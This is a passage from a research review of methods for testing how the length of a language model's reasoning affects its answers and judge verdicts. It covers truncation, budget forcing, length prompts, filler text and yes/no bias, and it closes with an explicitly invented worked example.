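| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5 | +32.1 | −1.0 | −18.4 | +10.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.4 | +33.1 | −1.6 | −13.3 | +10.8 |

Ballon and colleagues attribute the gains to content relevant to the question, not to context length or reasoning style. The random control supports this well, since thousands of meaningless tokens changed accuracy by about four points at most. The swap control is harder to interpret because another question's reasoning is misleading as well as irrelevant. On MMLU-Pro, gpt-oss-20b scored 50.5 points higher with its own traces than with swapped ones, but only 32.1 of those points are a gain over no reasoning, and the other 18.4 come from the swapped text lowering accuracy.

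Shuffled traces helped a little in every case. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Makes Chain-of-Thought Work at Probe Time?*, also found that a rationale with its words in random order works substantially better than no rationale. They attribute this to the words themselves, but part of the effect may have a simpler explanation, which is that a shuffled full trace still contains every mention of the answer the model settled on.

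Accuracy generally rose along the trace, most steeply after the 60% mark. But reasoning also turned right answers into wrong ones on 7% to 11% of GPQA questions and 4% to 5% of MMLU-Pro questions. The models' confidence also rose along the trace, whether their answers were right or wrong.

A model that gives a wrong answer when cut short can still reach the right one if it keeps reasoning. Ballon and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b partial traces that had led gpt-oss-20b to a wrong answer on GPQA. When forced to answer immediately, the larger model was right 19.3% of the time and repeated the smaller model's mistake 55.9% of the time. Letting it continue reasoning first raised its accuracy to 55.4% and lowered the rate of repeated mistakes to 27.6%. A forced answer therefore reflects only the reasoning so far, and may greatly understate what the model could work out by continuing.

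### Wrong answers and missing answers

Models can apparently score lower with partial reasoning than with none. *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens four commercial models normally used on mathematics problems, then limited them to 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number. At the 50% limit, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% when it reasoned and 53% when told to answer directly. At the 30% limit, the scores were 7% and 47%. The paper concludes that incomplete reasoning "actively" misleads models.

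That conclusion holds only if the model gave wrong answers, and the published scores don't show that it did. *Broken Chains* counts a problem as solved if the final answer matches the reference exactly. It doesn't report missing answers separately from wrong ones, and it doesn't describe any step that ends the reasoning and asks for an answer when the tokens run out. Without such a step, a model still reasoning at the limit would score zero on that problem without having been misled.

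According to the paper's appendix, these tests used AIME, a competition for secondary-school students, and the percentages fit a set of 30 problems. If there were 30, DeepSeek solved 16 directly and 5 with half its reasoning. It would score the same 17% whether it finished early on 5 problems, got them all right and left the other 25 unanswered, or answered all 30 and got 25 wrong. The gap of 11 problems is too large to put down to chance, but its cause is unclear.

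"Half budget" was also a different number of tokens for direct answers than for reasoning, because each limit was a share of what the model normally used in that condition. Grok 4.1 scored 83% with a tenth of its usual reasoning budget. It may depend less on its full reasoning than other models do, or it may have fitted its answer within the limit more often.

When researchers request an answer after the cut, the drop largely disappears. In Ballon and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose from the no-reasoning level as the trace grew. Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, interrupted Qwen3-4B at fixed token limits on GSM8K, then closed the reasoning and allowed 200 more tokens for an answer. Accuracy was 19.0% after 32 tokens of reasoning, 54.7% after 256 and 94.5% with a limit of 8,192. These are other models and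 mostly easier problems, so partial reasoning might still lead DeepSeek to wrong answers on AIME. Missing answers are the more likely explanation for the drop, and anyone with the saved responses could check this by counting the responses without an answer.

### Finished and unfinished traces

Requesting an answer from every trace leaves another problem. If researchers stop two models, or one model under two settings, after 512 tokens, some answers will come from finished reasoning and others from reasoning that hadn't yet reached a conclusion.

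Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions at a "low effort" and a "high effort" setting, and is forced to answer if it is still reasoning at 512 tokens. On 60 questions, neither setting has finished by then, and each gets 30 right. On the other 40, low effort has finished and gets 32 right, while high effort is cut off and gets 20 right. Low effort scores 62% and high effort 50%. The whole gap comes from the 40 questions on which only low effort had finished, so it doesn't show that low effort reasons better token for token.

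Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, found much the same pattern in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which have trained settings for reasoning effort. They compared each completed low- or medium-effort trace with the high-effort trace on the same question, after cutting the high-effort trace to the same length. The lower setting was ahead by 14.5 to 26.3 points.

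To find out why, they stopped every trace at 512 tokens and sorted the pairs by which traces had finished. Two models, two benchmarks and two lower effort settings gave eight comparisons. Pairs in which only the lower-effort trace had finished contributed between 3.4 and 15.8 points to the lower setting's lead, the largest positive share in all eight. Pairs in which neither trace had finished contributed between −1.0 and +3.2 points, and no accuracy difference within those pairs was clearly different from zero. High effort could still be more accurate when allowed to finish.

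Comparing only unfinished traces removes this imbalance but changes which questions are included. By 8,192 tokens, only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's GPQA traces and 9.1% of gpt-oss-20b's were still unfinished, mostly on questions the models found hard. Accuracy on unfinished traces can therefore stay flat while accuracy over all questions rises.

Cutting each trace at a percentage of its length avoids mixing finished and unfinished traces, since any cut below 100% leaves every trace unfinished. But the cut traces then differ widely in length. A tenth of Qwen3-4B's trace about the planets is over 700 tokens, while gpt-oss-20b's entire trace on the same question is only a few hundred.

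An instruction can change both when a model finishes reasoning and what it works out before finishing. Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and prioritise an early usable answer. At 512 tokens, its MMLU-Pro accuracy rose from 59.7% to 63.5%. Among pairs in which neither trace had finished, the gain was 2.7 points, so the instruction improved the partial reasoning too. A different prompt, which stated a token limit, shortened traces by 12% to 17% but had small and mixed effects on accuracy at equal length.

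### Stopping where the model would not have stopped

Models normally end their own reasoning after reaching a conclusion. Cutting Qwen3-4B's planet trace to its first tenth stops it in the middle of a sentence about density. Some of the lost accuracy may come from this unfamiliar interruption rather than from the missing reasoning.

Silvestri and Cetin's training method provides some evidence for this. A frozen copy of the model writes a full trace and an answer. A second copy sees only the first part of that trace, cut at a random point, and learns to give each possible answer the same probability as the frozen copy did after the full trace. With 128 tokens of reasoning, this training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K from 26.3% to 63.5%. With 8,192 tokens, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.6%.

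If the missing reasoning were indispensable, practice with cut traces could not make up for it. But the trained models wrote their own traces in the tests, and these were shorter than before, so 128 tokens may have covered more of the solution. Giving both versions of the model the same cut traces would separate this effect from that of familiarity with cut traces. The benefit also varied by task. Training on GSM8K raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 45.4% to 58.8% at 512 tokens but hardly changed accuracy on Countdown, a number puzzle. Familiarity therefore probably explains part of the loss from truncation, but these figures don't show how much.

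A model may also keep reasoning after researchers try to stop it. Many reasoning models write a special marker when they finish thinking, and researchers insert this marker to cut the reasoning short. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that some models then continue reasoning in what should be the answer and write a second marker when they finish. With the two methods they tested for choosing when to stop, this happened in 34% and 23% of QwQ-32B's responses, 16% and 28% of R1-Distill-14B's, and under 3% of Qwen3-14B's, averaged over five benchmarks.

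On MATH problems, R1-Distill-14B never continued reasoning in its answer when it had ended its reasoning naturally, but it did so about 40% of the time when at least 90% of the trace had been cut. This hidden reasoning can be long, with a median of 4,674 tokens on AIME under one method. An experimenter who records such a response as "the answer after a tenth of the reasoning" will conclude that the model settled on its answer earlier than it did.

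Koh and colleagues suppressed most of the extra reasoning by making the model attend more strongly to the inserted marker. Accuracy then fell from 91.9% to 79.8% on the MATH responses in which R1-Distill-14B had resumed reasoning, so the resumed reasoning seems to have helped the model answer some of these problems correctly.

Ballon and colleagues prevented this by accepting a single token, which leaves no room for further reasoning. But that creates a problem if the model would otherwise begin with something other than an option letter. Qwen3-8B put its answers in a formatting command for a box in 27% of its traces. It then tended to start its final answer with the same command, and the most probable option letter was often just "A". On MMLU-Pro, the forced answer after a full trace was "A" for 68.3% of the traces with the command and 11.4% of those without it, and accuracy was 33.6% and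 71.6% respectively. Qwen3-8B's accuracy even fell between the 90% cut and the full trace.

The wording that closes the reasoning could also matter. For the Qwen models, Ballon and colleagues added a sentence saying the user had limited time and the model must answer now, but using only the end-of-thinking marker gave similar curves. Other wording has had much larger effects. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) replaced the last line of worked GSM8K solutions with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." and asked models for the answer. Qwen2.5-7B returned the negative of the number in 94 of 100 cases, and its accuracy was 6%. With a more neutral sentence there, its accuracy was 27%.

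### Conclusions stated near the end

In most traces, the answer appears in the last few sentences, as Lanham and colleagues observed in theirs. Cutting a trace before that point removes the answer along with the reasoning that leads to it. If accuracy jumps near the end of the curve, the final steps may have mattered, or the model may have copied the stated answer.

Garcia examined this by corrupting reasoning steps instead of truncating them, for example by changing a number or swapping plus for minus. In GSM8K solutions that end with a line giving the answer, corrupting the last third lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points. After Garcia removed the answer line but kept all the reasoning, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so most of the last third's apparent importance came from that line.

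Garcia then varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The table gives the share of correct answers from Qwen2.5-3B and then Qwen3-8B:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% / 100% | 40% / 35% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% / 99% | 2% / 5% |

Both models mostly followed the answer line, but the reasoning also affected their answers. When the line was wrong, correct reasoning raised accuracy from almost nothing to 35% or 40%. The answer line had less effect on larger models. Qwen2.5-32B answered correctly 94% of the time when a wrong line followed correct reasoning. The finding therefore applies best to small models reading short solutions that end with an explicit answer line, and it might not hold for current large models.

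The late part of an early-answering curve still calls for caution. In the planet question, the options are scrambled, so planet "c" is answer D. In its trace, gpt-oss-20b works out that planet c is densest well before it works out which answer letter that is. A cut between these two steps could produce the answer "C", which would count as wrong even though the physics was finished.

One check is to delete every sentence that states the answer from the full trace and ask the model again. If accuracy stays high, the remaining reasoning is enough to produce the answer. Qwen2.5-3B passed this check in Garcia's results, answering correctly 96% of the time without the answer line and 6% of the time from the question alone. Nothing should replace the deleted sentences, given how one placeholder sentence affected Qwen2.5-7B.

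### Yes/no questions

None of these experiments asked for a yes/no verdict. The same procedure works for yes/no verdicts, but a model forced to answer before its reasoning reaches a conclusion may default to one of the two words. How the yes rate changes with the amount of reasoning kept then depends on that default.

Suppose a model sees equal numbers of items that deserve yes and no. After full reasoning, it says yes to 84% of the first kind and 16% of the second. Without reasoning, it cannot tell them apart and says yes to 85% of everything. Halfway through, it has reached its final verdict on half the items and falls back on its default for the rest. A second model reasons equally well but says yes to only 15% of everything by default. Each cell gives the yes rate, with hits and false alarms in brackets:

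| | No reasoning | Half the trace | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default yes | 85% (85%, 85%) | 67.5% (84.5%, 50.5%) | 50% (84%, 16%) |
| Default no | 15% (15%, 15%) | 32.5% (49.5%, 15.5%) | 50% (84%, 16%) |

Longer reasoning raises sensitivity in both models, from 0 to about 1 and then to about 2. The first model seems to become stricter and the second more lenient only because their yes rates without reasoning were different. Researchers therefore have to measure the yes rate without reasoning, separately for items that deserve yes and items that deserve no, using the same closing text as at the other cuts.

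The default also affects agreement. If a model answers yes to 90% of items both with and without reasoning, the two sets of verdicts will agree 82% of the time even if they are unrelated. Lanham and colleagues' inference would then lead to the wrong conclusion that the model had mostly chosen its answers before reasoning. With four or more options and no strong favourite, chance agreement is far lower.

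A long text in the context may shift the model's default answer. Ballon and colleagues' random and swap controls can measure this shift because they record the model's answer after the same number of irrelevant tokens. If the yes rate rises as much with a random string as with the model's own trace, the rise gives no information about the reasoning. Reversed wordings like Dong and colleagues' would show whether the default is only a preference for the word "yes".

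Responses with no verdict need their own column in the results. A program that searches each response for "yes" and counts everything else as "no" will count every unfinished response as a "no". The yes rate would then fall as the cuts got earlier, even if the model had never changed a verdict.

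## Making a model reason at length before it answers

Early answering only tests reasoning shorter than the model would normally produce. To test longer reasoning, researchers have to extend it by asking for a very long response, setting a minimum word count, preventing the model from ending its reasoning, or giving it extra text to answer from.

Comparing naturally long and short reasoning can't replace making a model reason at length, because a model's first idea can affect how long it reasons. *Value Leakage* (2026) examines whether models' values bias their numerical estimates. On eight of nine questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was less biased when it reasoned longer. But most models reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the "bad" side of a threshold, so the first estimate could explain both the longer reasoning and the lower bias.

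### Asking for more reasoning

Reasoning models respond only weakly to requests to think harder. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave three models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, once with a standard prompt and once with a prompt asking for maximum reasoning effort. They tried several wordings and reported the one that worked best.

| Model | Reasoning tokens, standard → maximum effort | Accuracy (%), standard → maximum effort |
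|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 → 28,755 | 74.5 → 74.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 → 10,624 | 72.7 → 73.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 → 27,525 | 73.8 → 73.9 |

Qwen3.5-27B wrote no more than before, so its unchanged accuracy gives no information about the effect of length. The other two models wrote about 15% more. Without the token counts, all three results would look like evidence that longer reasoning makes little difference.

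A word limit is a more precise request, but models don't follow it reliably either. In April 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published Nishimura-Gasparian's tests of whether reasoning models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as writing in capitals or staying under a word limit. Fine-tuning four open models on 240 examples of reasoning that followed such instructions raised average compliance on a separate test suite from 2.9% to 8.8%. On the suite that supplied the training instructions, compliance rose at least slightly for most instructions but fell for the word limit, even though the training examples included word limits. In one case, gpt-oss-120b kept its reasoning under 43 words before fine-tuning but not afterwards.

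These limits were maximums, so the tests didn't measure how well models meet a minimum. They found that a model can get better at following instructions about its reasoning while getting worse at controlling how long that reasoning is. The models also complied less when they used more reasoning effort, which is a problem for experiments on very long reasoning.

A model may also spend extra words on the instruction itself. Nishimura-Gasparian found that Qwen3.5 and Kimi models often discussed the instruction in their reasoning. A fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, told to put "meow" between its words, did so but produced no coherent reasoning. A model told to write at least 1,000 words may likewise reach that minimum by counting words or repeating itself, so researchers need to read some of the extra text as well as measure its length.

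User-set thinking budgets limit how long a model can reason, but they don't measure how long it does. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compares cognitive biases at budgets of 0, 1,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. A model that needs only 600 tokens can reason identically under the last three. Reasoning cannot be switched off in two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-thinking, so the study uses related models without reasoning for the zero point. For those families, the step from 0 to 1,000 tokens also changes the model.

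Researchers also have to count the words in the reasoning and the final answer separately, because a request for a longer response may lengthen only the answer. If that answer opens with "yes" and then explains why, the extra words come after the verdict and cannot affect it.

### The instruction and the tokens it produces

Comparing all the responses under two prompts measures the effect of giving the instruction, whether or not each response followed it. For Gemma, the maximum-effort prompt raised accuracy by 1.1 points and added 1,384 tokens. Dividing the two gives 0.8 points per thousand tokens, but this ratio isn't necessarily the effect of length, because the instruction may have affected accuracy in other ways.

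The same calculation gives a badly misleading result for Qwen3.5-27B. Its accuracy fell by 0.1 points and its reasoning shortened by 16 tokens, which works out to a gain of about 6 points per thousand additional tokens. This makes the model that ignored the prompt appear to benefit most from longer reasoning, even though its accuracy changed by less than one problem in 400.

Economists call this kind of division an instrumental-variable estimate. It is valid only if the instruction clearly changes the length of the reasoning and affects the answer only through the number of tokens. A prompt that asks for thoroughness fails the second condition if it also makes the model check its work. The instruction must also not lengthen reasoning on some questions and shorten it on others, because the changes in length can cancel out on average even when their effects on accuracy do not. Even a valid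 estimate is an average over the lengths tested, so it cannot show, for example, that the first thousand extra tokens help and the next ten thousand do harm.

Keeping only the responses that complied causes a different problem, because compliance can depend on how hard the question is. Suppose a model gives the same answers with or without a length instruction, and gets 45 of 50 easy questions and 25 of 50 hard ones right. Told to write at least 1,000 words, it reaches the minimum on 10 easy questions, of which it gets 9 right, and 40 hard ones, of which it gets 20 right. The compliant responses are right 58% of the time, compared with 70% for all responses without the instruction.

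### Preventing the model from stopping

In 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues introduced budget forcing, which relies much less on the model following instructions to reason at length. When the model is about to write the marker that ends its reasoning, a program blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait", and the model continues. The program can repeat this as often as the experimenter wants.

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models reason for longer than they normally would on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME. On GSM8K, the smallest model normally used 385 tokens and got 82.2% right. Forcing it to continue to an average of 1,100 tokens raised accuracy to 87.3%, but at 15,980 tokens accuracy was down to 70.3%. On MATH-500, the same model started at 83.2% with 2,657 tokens, gained 1.5 points by 4,983 tokens and fell to 78.3%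 by 16,109. Accuracy rose and then fell for every model on every benchmark. Ghosal and colleagues also cite "Thoughtology", Marjanović and colleagues' study of DeepSeek-R1, which found that accuracy on AIME generally fell as reasoning tokens increased.

Adding "Wait" lengthens the reasoning, but it also suggests that something in the preceding text is wrong. In one transcript, the model correctly calculates that a man made $70,000 by renovating a house. It still gives that answer after about 5,000 tokens of forced reasoning, but after 12,000 tokens it answers −$10,000. In another, it correctly totals a family's kittens at 40. With a higher minimum length, it alternates between 33 and 40 and finishes with "I think I've spent enough time on this. The answer is 33." The decline in accuracy therefore shows the effect of a program repeatedly prompting the model to reconsider its conclusion. A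 model that keeps reasoning because it hasn't finished might not show the same decline.

Ghosal and colleagues also imposed exact budgets of 256 to 16,384 tokens, which lengthen some traces and cut others short. At 1,024 tokens, the smallest model has to continue far beyond its usual length on GSM8K but stop at less than half its usual length on MATH-500. In one transcript, the model has to simplify the square root of 242. With 256 tokens, it correctly answers 11√2. With 2,048, it keeps redoing the factorisation, its reasoning breaks off in the middle of an equation beginning "242 = 2 *", and its final answer is 2. Ghosal and colleagues attribute the error to extended thinking, but the interruption is at least as likely a cause.

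A minimum length introduces a different bias because it only affects traces that would otherwise have been shorter. A minimum of 1,024 tokens would lengthen most of this model's GSM8K traces but leave many of its MATH-500 traces unchanged. The treatment would therefore apply mainly to easy questions, where more reasoning can help the least.

### Why accuracy rises and then falls

Ghosal and colleagues argue that the early gains are an illusion, because forcing a model to continue mainly makes its answers more varied. They measured this with entropy, which is zero if the model always gives the same answer and rises as its answers vary more. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 at 385 tokens to 2.79 at 6,136.

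Their mathematical model treats answers as points on a line. The model's answers follow a normal distribution, and the reward is a bell curve centred on the best answer. If d is the distance between the two centres and S is the sum of the two variances, then:

expected reward = (1 / √(2πS)) · exp(−d² / 2S)

This is greatest when S equals d². If the model's typical answer is far from the best one, spreading out its answers helps at first because more of them land near the best answer. Beyond that point, too many land elsewhere. If the typical answer is already close to the best one, more spread only moves answers away from it.

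This explanation doesn't fit mathematics problems well, because an answer close to the right number is still wrong. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3%, so at least 29% of the wrong answers became right. Random variation is unlikely to have corrected that many, so some of the "Wait" insertions probably made the model find real errors. The entropy measurements show that answers became more varied, but they don't show that this caused the early gains.

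The same paper includes a control for the total number of tokens. Using about 16,000 tokens on one forced trace lowered the smallest model's GSM8K accuracy by about 12 points. Dividing the same number of tokens among several independent traces and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by about 10 points. The total number of tokens therefore cannot explain the difference between the two results.

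Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When More Is Less*, also find an inverted U, with accuracy rising and then falling as the chain of thought gets longer. They attribute the fall to errors that accumulate across steps. The best length is longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each of a solution's n steps fails with probability 0.01 + 1/n², where 0.01 is the risk in any step and 1/n² is the added risk of fitting too much work into one step. The solution succeeds 77% of the time with 5 steps, 82% with 10 and 65% with 40. If a harder problem raises 1/n² to 4/n², the solution succeeds 60% of the time with 10 steps, 67% with 20 and 60% with 40, so the best length doubles. A peak at 1,100 tokens for a small model on school arithmetic is therefore a poor guide to how long a stronger judge should reason about a proof.

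In this calculation, adding steps divides the work into smaller parts, which changes the content of the reasoning. Wang and Reid compared pairs that follow the same plan, so their near-zero result doesn't contradict an inverted U.

### Supplying a longer version of the reasoning

Rewriting a trace gives the experimenter more control over its content. Wang and Reid took the concise and wordy rewrites described earlier, masked their numbers so that a model couldn't copy the answer from the trace, and had the model complete the phrase "The answer is". They tested four models on eight benchmarks. In 25 of the 32 combinations, the wordy version led to higher accuracy under at least one of their two methods for selecting rewrites. When a language model selected the rewrites, the gains were typically 1 to 4 percentage points.

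The concise and wordy versions contain the same steps before masking, but they may not be equally informative afterwards. In one example about toys, masking reduces the concise version to arithmetic symbols between blanks, while the wordy version still describes a boy getting more toys, giving some away and doubling what is left. When Wang and Reid masked numbers more aggressively, the advantage of wordy rewrites grew by a median factor of 3.24. For Qwen3-4B on SVAMP, a set of short word problems, it grew from 0.5 to 22.6 points. They conclude that the wording itself helps the model, but the larger gap partly reflects a difference in content, because masking removes more useful information from the concise version.

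Wordy rewrites by Qwen3-32B raised OLMo-2-7B's score on GSM8K by 4.1 points, while OLMo's own wordy rewrites raised it by 0.6. Qwen's rewrites were typically both longer and better written, so this comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of quality.

A supplied rewrite is also unfamiliar to the model. In a pilot test by Wang and Reid, a model would not have begun its reasoning with the first token of any of 335 wordy rewrites. Experiments with supplied rewrites measure how well a model uses text it is given, which may differ from what it gains by writing more itself.

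### Filler

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with a string of dots of similar length and found no gain over answering directly. The model had not been trained to use the dots, however. Pfau and colleagues later found that models can learn to use meaningless tokens on some algorithmic tasks, although the training needs very detailed supervision.

Wang and Reid used fluent filler instead of dots. For each GSM8K problem, Qwen3-32B wrote out the reference solution at several lengths, and six models answered after reading one version. The concise version averaged 19 words and a fuller one 139. The filler version was the concise solution padded to about 119 words with text that contained no reasoning. The table gives differences in accuracy in percentage points:

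| Model | Filler minus concise | Fuller solution minus filler |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +4.9 | +24.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

The conclusion that length-matched filler "recovers none" of the benefit is slightly too strong. Mistral-7B gained 4.9 points from filler, about a sixth of what it gained from the fuller solution, and the confidence interval excludes zero. The other five models gained almost nothing or lost accuracy. The filler was meant to match the longest solutions, which averaged 285 words, but it contained fewer than half as many words. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the effect of roughly 100 words of filler, but weaker evidence about larger amounts.

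Adding filler to a prompt to increase length can instead shorten the model's reasoning. When Rodionov and colleagues put long passages of Shakespeare before a mathematics problem, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning shrank from 24,180 tokens to 11,876. A few hundred irrelevant tokens could shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%. To see where the reduction came from, they removed the last 64 tokens of Qwen3-32B's reasoning traces and let the model continue. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time without added text and 46% of the time with 16,000 irrelevant tokens in the prompt. With the filler, it also wrote "wait" and "alternatively" less often. An experimenter who adds filler to a prompt to equalise total length may therefore end up comparing responses that also differ in how much the model checked its work.

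The irrelevant text also changed the effect of asking for more checking. Rodionov and colleagues took traces that Gemma had written after the irrelevant text and added "Wait, let's check everything again." With the irrelevant text still present, the average trace grew by 1,806 tokens and accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3%. With it removed, the average trace grew by 4,049 tokens and accuracy reached 71.8%. Removing the text may have raised accuracy by itself, but the comparison shows that the same added sentence can produce very different amounts of reasoning.

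### The 26-point gain from brevity

If forced length can do harm, limiting length might help. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 problems and selected 115 on which small models had done better than large ones. Hakim reports that asking four large models for brief responses to these 115 problems raised their accuracy by 26.3 percentage points, from 40.2% to 66.5%, and shortened their median response from 197 tokens to 78.

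Because Hakim chose problems on which large models had failed under the standard prompt, almost any change of prompt could have raised their scores. A prompt asking for longer responses would have been a useful control. The small models, which had done well on the same problems, lost 3.1 points with the brief prompt, which fits this explanation. The 115 problems are only 7.7% of the total, and Hakim did not test the brief prompt on the rest. If it left accuracy on those unchanged, the overall gain would be about two points.

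The brief prompts also changed the format of the answers. For multiple-choice questions, the standard prompt contained just the question and the word "Answer", while the brief one asked for a letter and one sentence of explanation. The scoring program counted a response as wrong if it could not find a clear answer. Hakim checked 200 randomly chosen responses and found that the program read 98.5% of them correctly. But any such errors would be concentrated in problems on which large models scored badly, so this check doesn't rule out a large effect on the 115 problems.

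A third prompt asked for only the answer, which cut the median response further, to 57 tokens. The large models scored 61.7% with this prompt, so they kept most of the gain with almost no room for reasoning. A change in format would explain this at least as well as a reduction in overthinking. The models scored 4.8 points higher with the brief prompt, which suggests that a little reasoning was still useful.

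The only yes/no benchmark in the study was BoolQ, which asks questions about a passage. The control prompt was supposed to leave length unrestricted, but it told models to answer with only "Yes" or "No". The brief prompt allowed up to ten words and asked for a reason, so it asked for more text than the control. Models again failed to comply, and their responses to the control prompt averaged more than 100 tokens. The gap between small and large models barely changed, from 23.5 to 24.3 points, but this is weak evidence about whether brevity helps with yes/no questions.

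### Yes/no answers

Wang and Reid tested longer rewrites on two tasks with yes/no answers. StrategyQA asks questions that require several pieces of general knowledge. The coin-flip task describes a series of people who do or don't turn over a coin and asks whether it is still heads up. The table shows how much higher accuracy was with the wordy rewrites than with the concise ones, in percentage points:

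| Model | StrategyQA | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | −2.6 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.3 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | −2.3 | −20.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | +5.7 | +16.4 |

None of the confidence intervals includes zero, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't all go in the same direction. In the separate experiment with reference solutions, longer versions also lowered StrategyQA accuracy, by 4.4 points for Phi-3-mini and 3.6 for Yi-1.5-9B. Verbosity can lower or raise accuracy on yes/no questions, and the direction can differ even between two models from the same family.

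These differences in accuracy could come from very different changes in the verdicts. Suppose a model gets 84% right on a balanced set of questions, with a d' of 2 and no bias towards yes or no. Its accuracy could drop by 20.6 points because its d' fell to 0.7 while it still answered yes half the time. The same drop could occur if its d' stayed at 2 but its criterion moved by 1.6, so that it answered yes to only 14% of the questions. Wang and Reid don't report yes rates, so their figures don't show which of these happened to Qwen3-30B.

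*Is Length Really A Liability?* (Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni, 2026) studied length with 999 BoolQ questions, but varied the length of the conversation before each question, from 1 to 21 turns. The model could answer yes, no or "I don't know". When the earlier turns were procedural exchanges unrelated to the question, all three models became more likely to be right rather than wrong as the number of turns grew. When the turns were misleading, Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate in longer conversations and said "I don't know" less often.

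This measures the effect of the conversation before the question, and a longer conversation need not lead to longer reasoning. In Rodionov and colleagues' tests, earlier turns on unrelated problems usually made the reasoning shorter. Neergaard and colleagues also report only the shares of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" answers. Calculating the yes rate would require separate figures for questions whose correct answer is yes and those whose correct answer is no.

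There does not appear to be any published study that forces a model to reason longer and reports how its yes rate changes. The nearest evidence concerns a different kind of willingness, that of answering at all. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compares models with reasoning switched on and off, or set to minimal, on two sets of factual questions. Adding its shares of correct and hallucinated answers gives the percentage of questions each model tried to answer:

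| Model | SimpleQA, without → with reasoning | FRAMES, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.6 → 56.3 | 25.0 → 80.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.4 → 62.7 | 83.9 → 77.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.7 → 70.5 | 42.0 → 58.7 |

Reasoning made GPT-5 and Gemini more willing to answer and GPT-5-mini less willing. It could plausibly shift a yes/no threshold in either direction too, but these results are limited evidence for that because the models chose how long to reason and declining to answer differs from answering no.

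Budget forcing could also change a model's yes rate without any useful reasoning. If the repeated use of "Wait" made a model reverse one verdict in ten at random, a yes rate of 80% would fall to 74%, and a yes rate of 20% would rise to 26%.

Random reversals can also raise accuracy on yes/no questions, because reversing a wrong verdict always makes it right. On questions where the model was right only 30% of the time, reversing one verdict in ten at random would raise accuracy to 34%. Ghosal and colleagues' explanation of the early gains is therefore more plausible for yes/no questions than for mathematics problems. An experimenter can test it by asking for the verdict just before the first "Wait" and again at the end. If the model has found real errors, it should reverse a larger share of wrong verdicts than of right ones.

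## Running the checks together on one yes/no question

Matching, truncating, rewriting and prompting for length each distort a verdict in a different way, so a team can run all of them on the same verdict and use each to check the others. No published study appears to have combined length matching, truncation and prompts for very long text this way. Wang and Reid come closest, with same-plan pairs and rewrites, but they measured the accuracy of a model's own answers, not a judge's verdicts. The example below is therefore invented.

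Two models answer the same 400 questions. A judge sees each trace, with the final answer shown separately, and says yes or no to whether the reasoning supports that answer. The first model's traces form set A and the second model's form set B. The team wants to know how much of the 20-point gap in yes rates between the two sets is due to length.

| Texts the judge reads | Average tokens | Yes rate |
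|---|---|---|
| A as written | 900 | 70% |
| B as written | 300 | 50% |
| Pairs from A and B matched for length | equal | 17 points higher for A |
| A cut off at 300 tokens | 300 | 38% |
| B cut off at 240 tokens | 240 | 35% |
| A rewritten as complete short texts | 300 | 66% |
| B's model prompted for 900 tokens | 900 | 53% |

### Where the 32 points went

Cutting A's traces to the length of B's lowers their yes rate to 38%, a drop of 32 points, which is more than the original gap between A and B. A team that stopped after this check would conclude that length explains A's advantage, and might even decide that A's reasoning is worse than B's, since 38% is below B's 50%.

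The cut to B shows why that is wrong. It removes only about 60 tokens from each trace, yet the yes rate falls by 15 points. Most of that fall probably comes from the visible break. The rewrites of A are as short as the cut copies, but they keep the argument and have a proper ending, and they lose only 4 points. That leaves 13 points for content that the cut removed and the rewrite kept:

32 (cutting A) = 15 (cut-off penalty) + 4 (length) + 13 (lost content)

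The other two checks give similar estimates of length's effect. Matching traces by length narrows the gap from 20 points to 17, and prompting B's model for longer traces raises its yes rate by 3 points. Matched pairs may contain unusual traces, rewrites may change the style, and prompted traces may contain more reasoning as well as more words. Such different faults would be unlikely to produce the same wrong answer three times. Length therefore seems to account for 3 or 4 of the 20 points.

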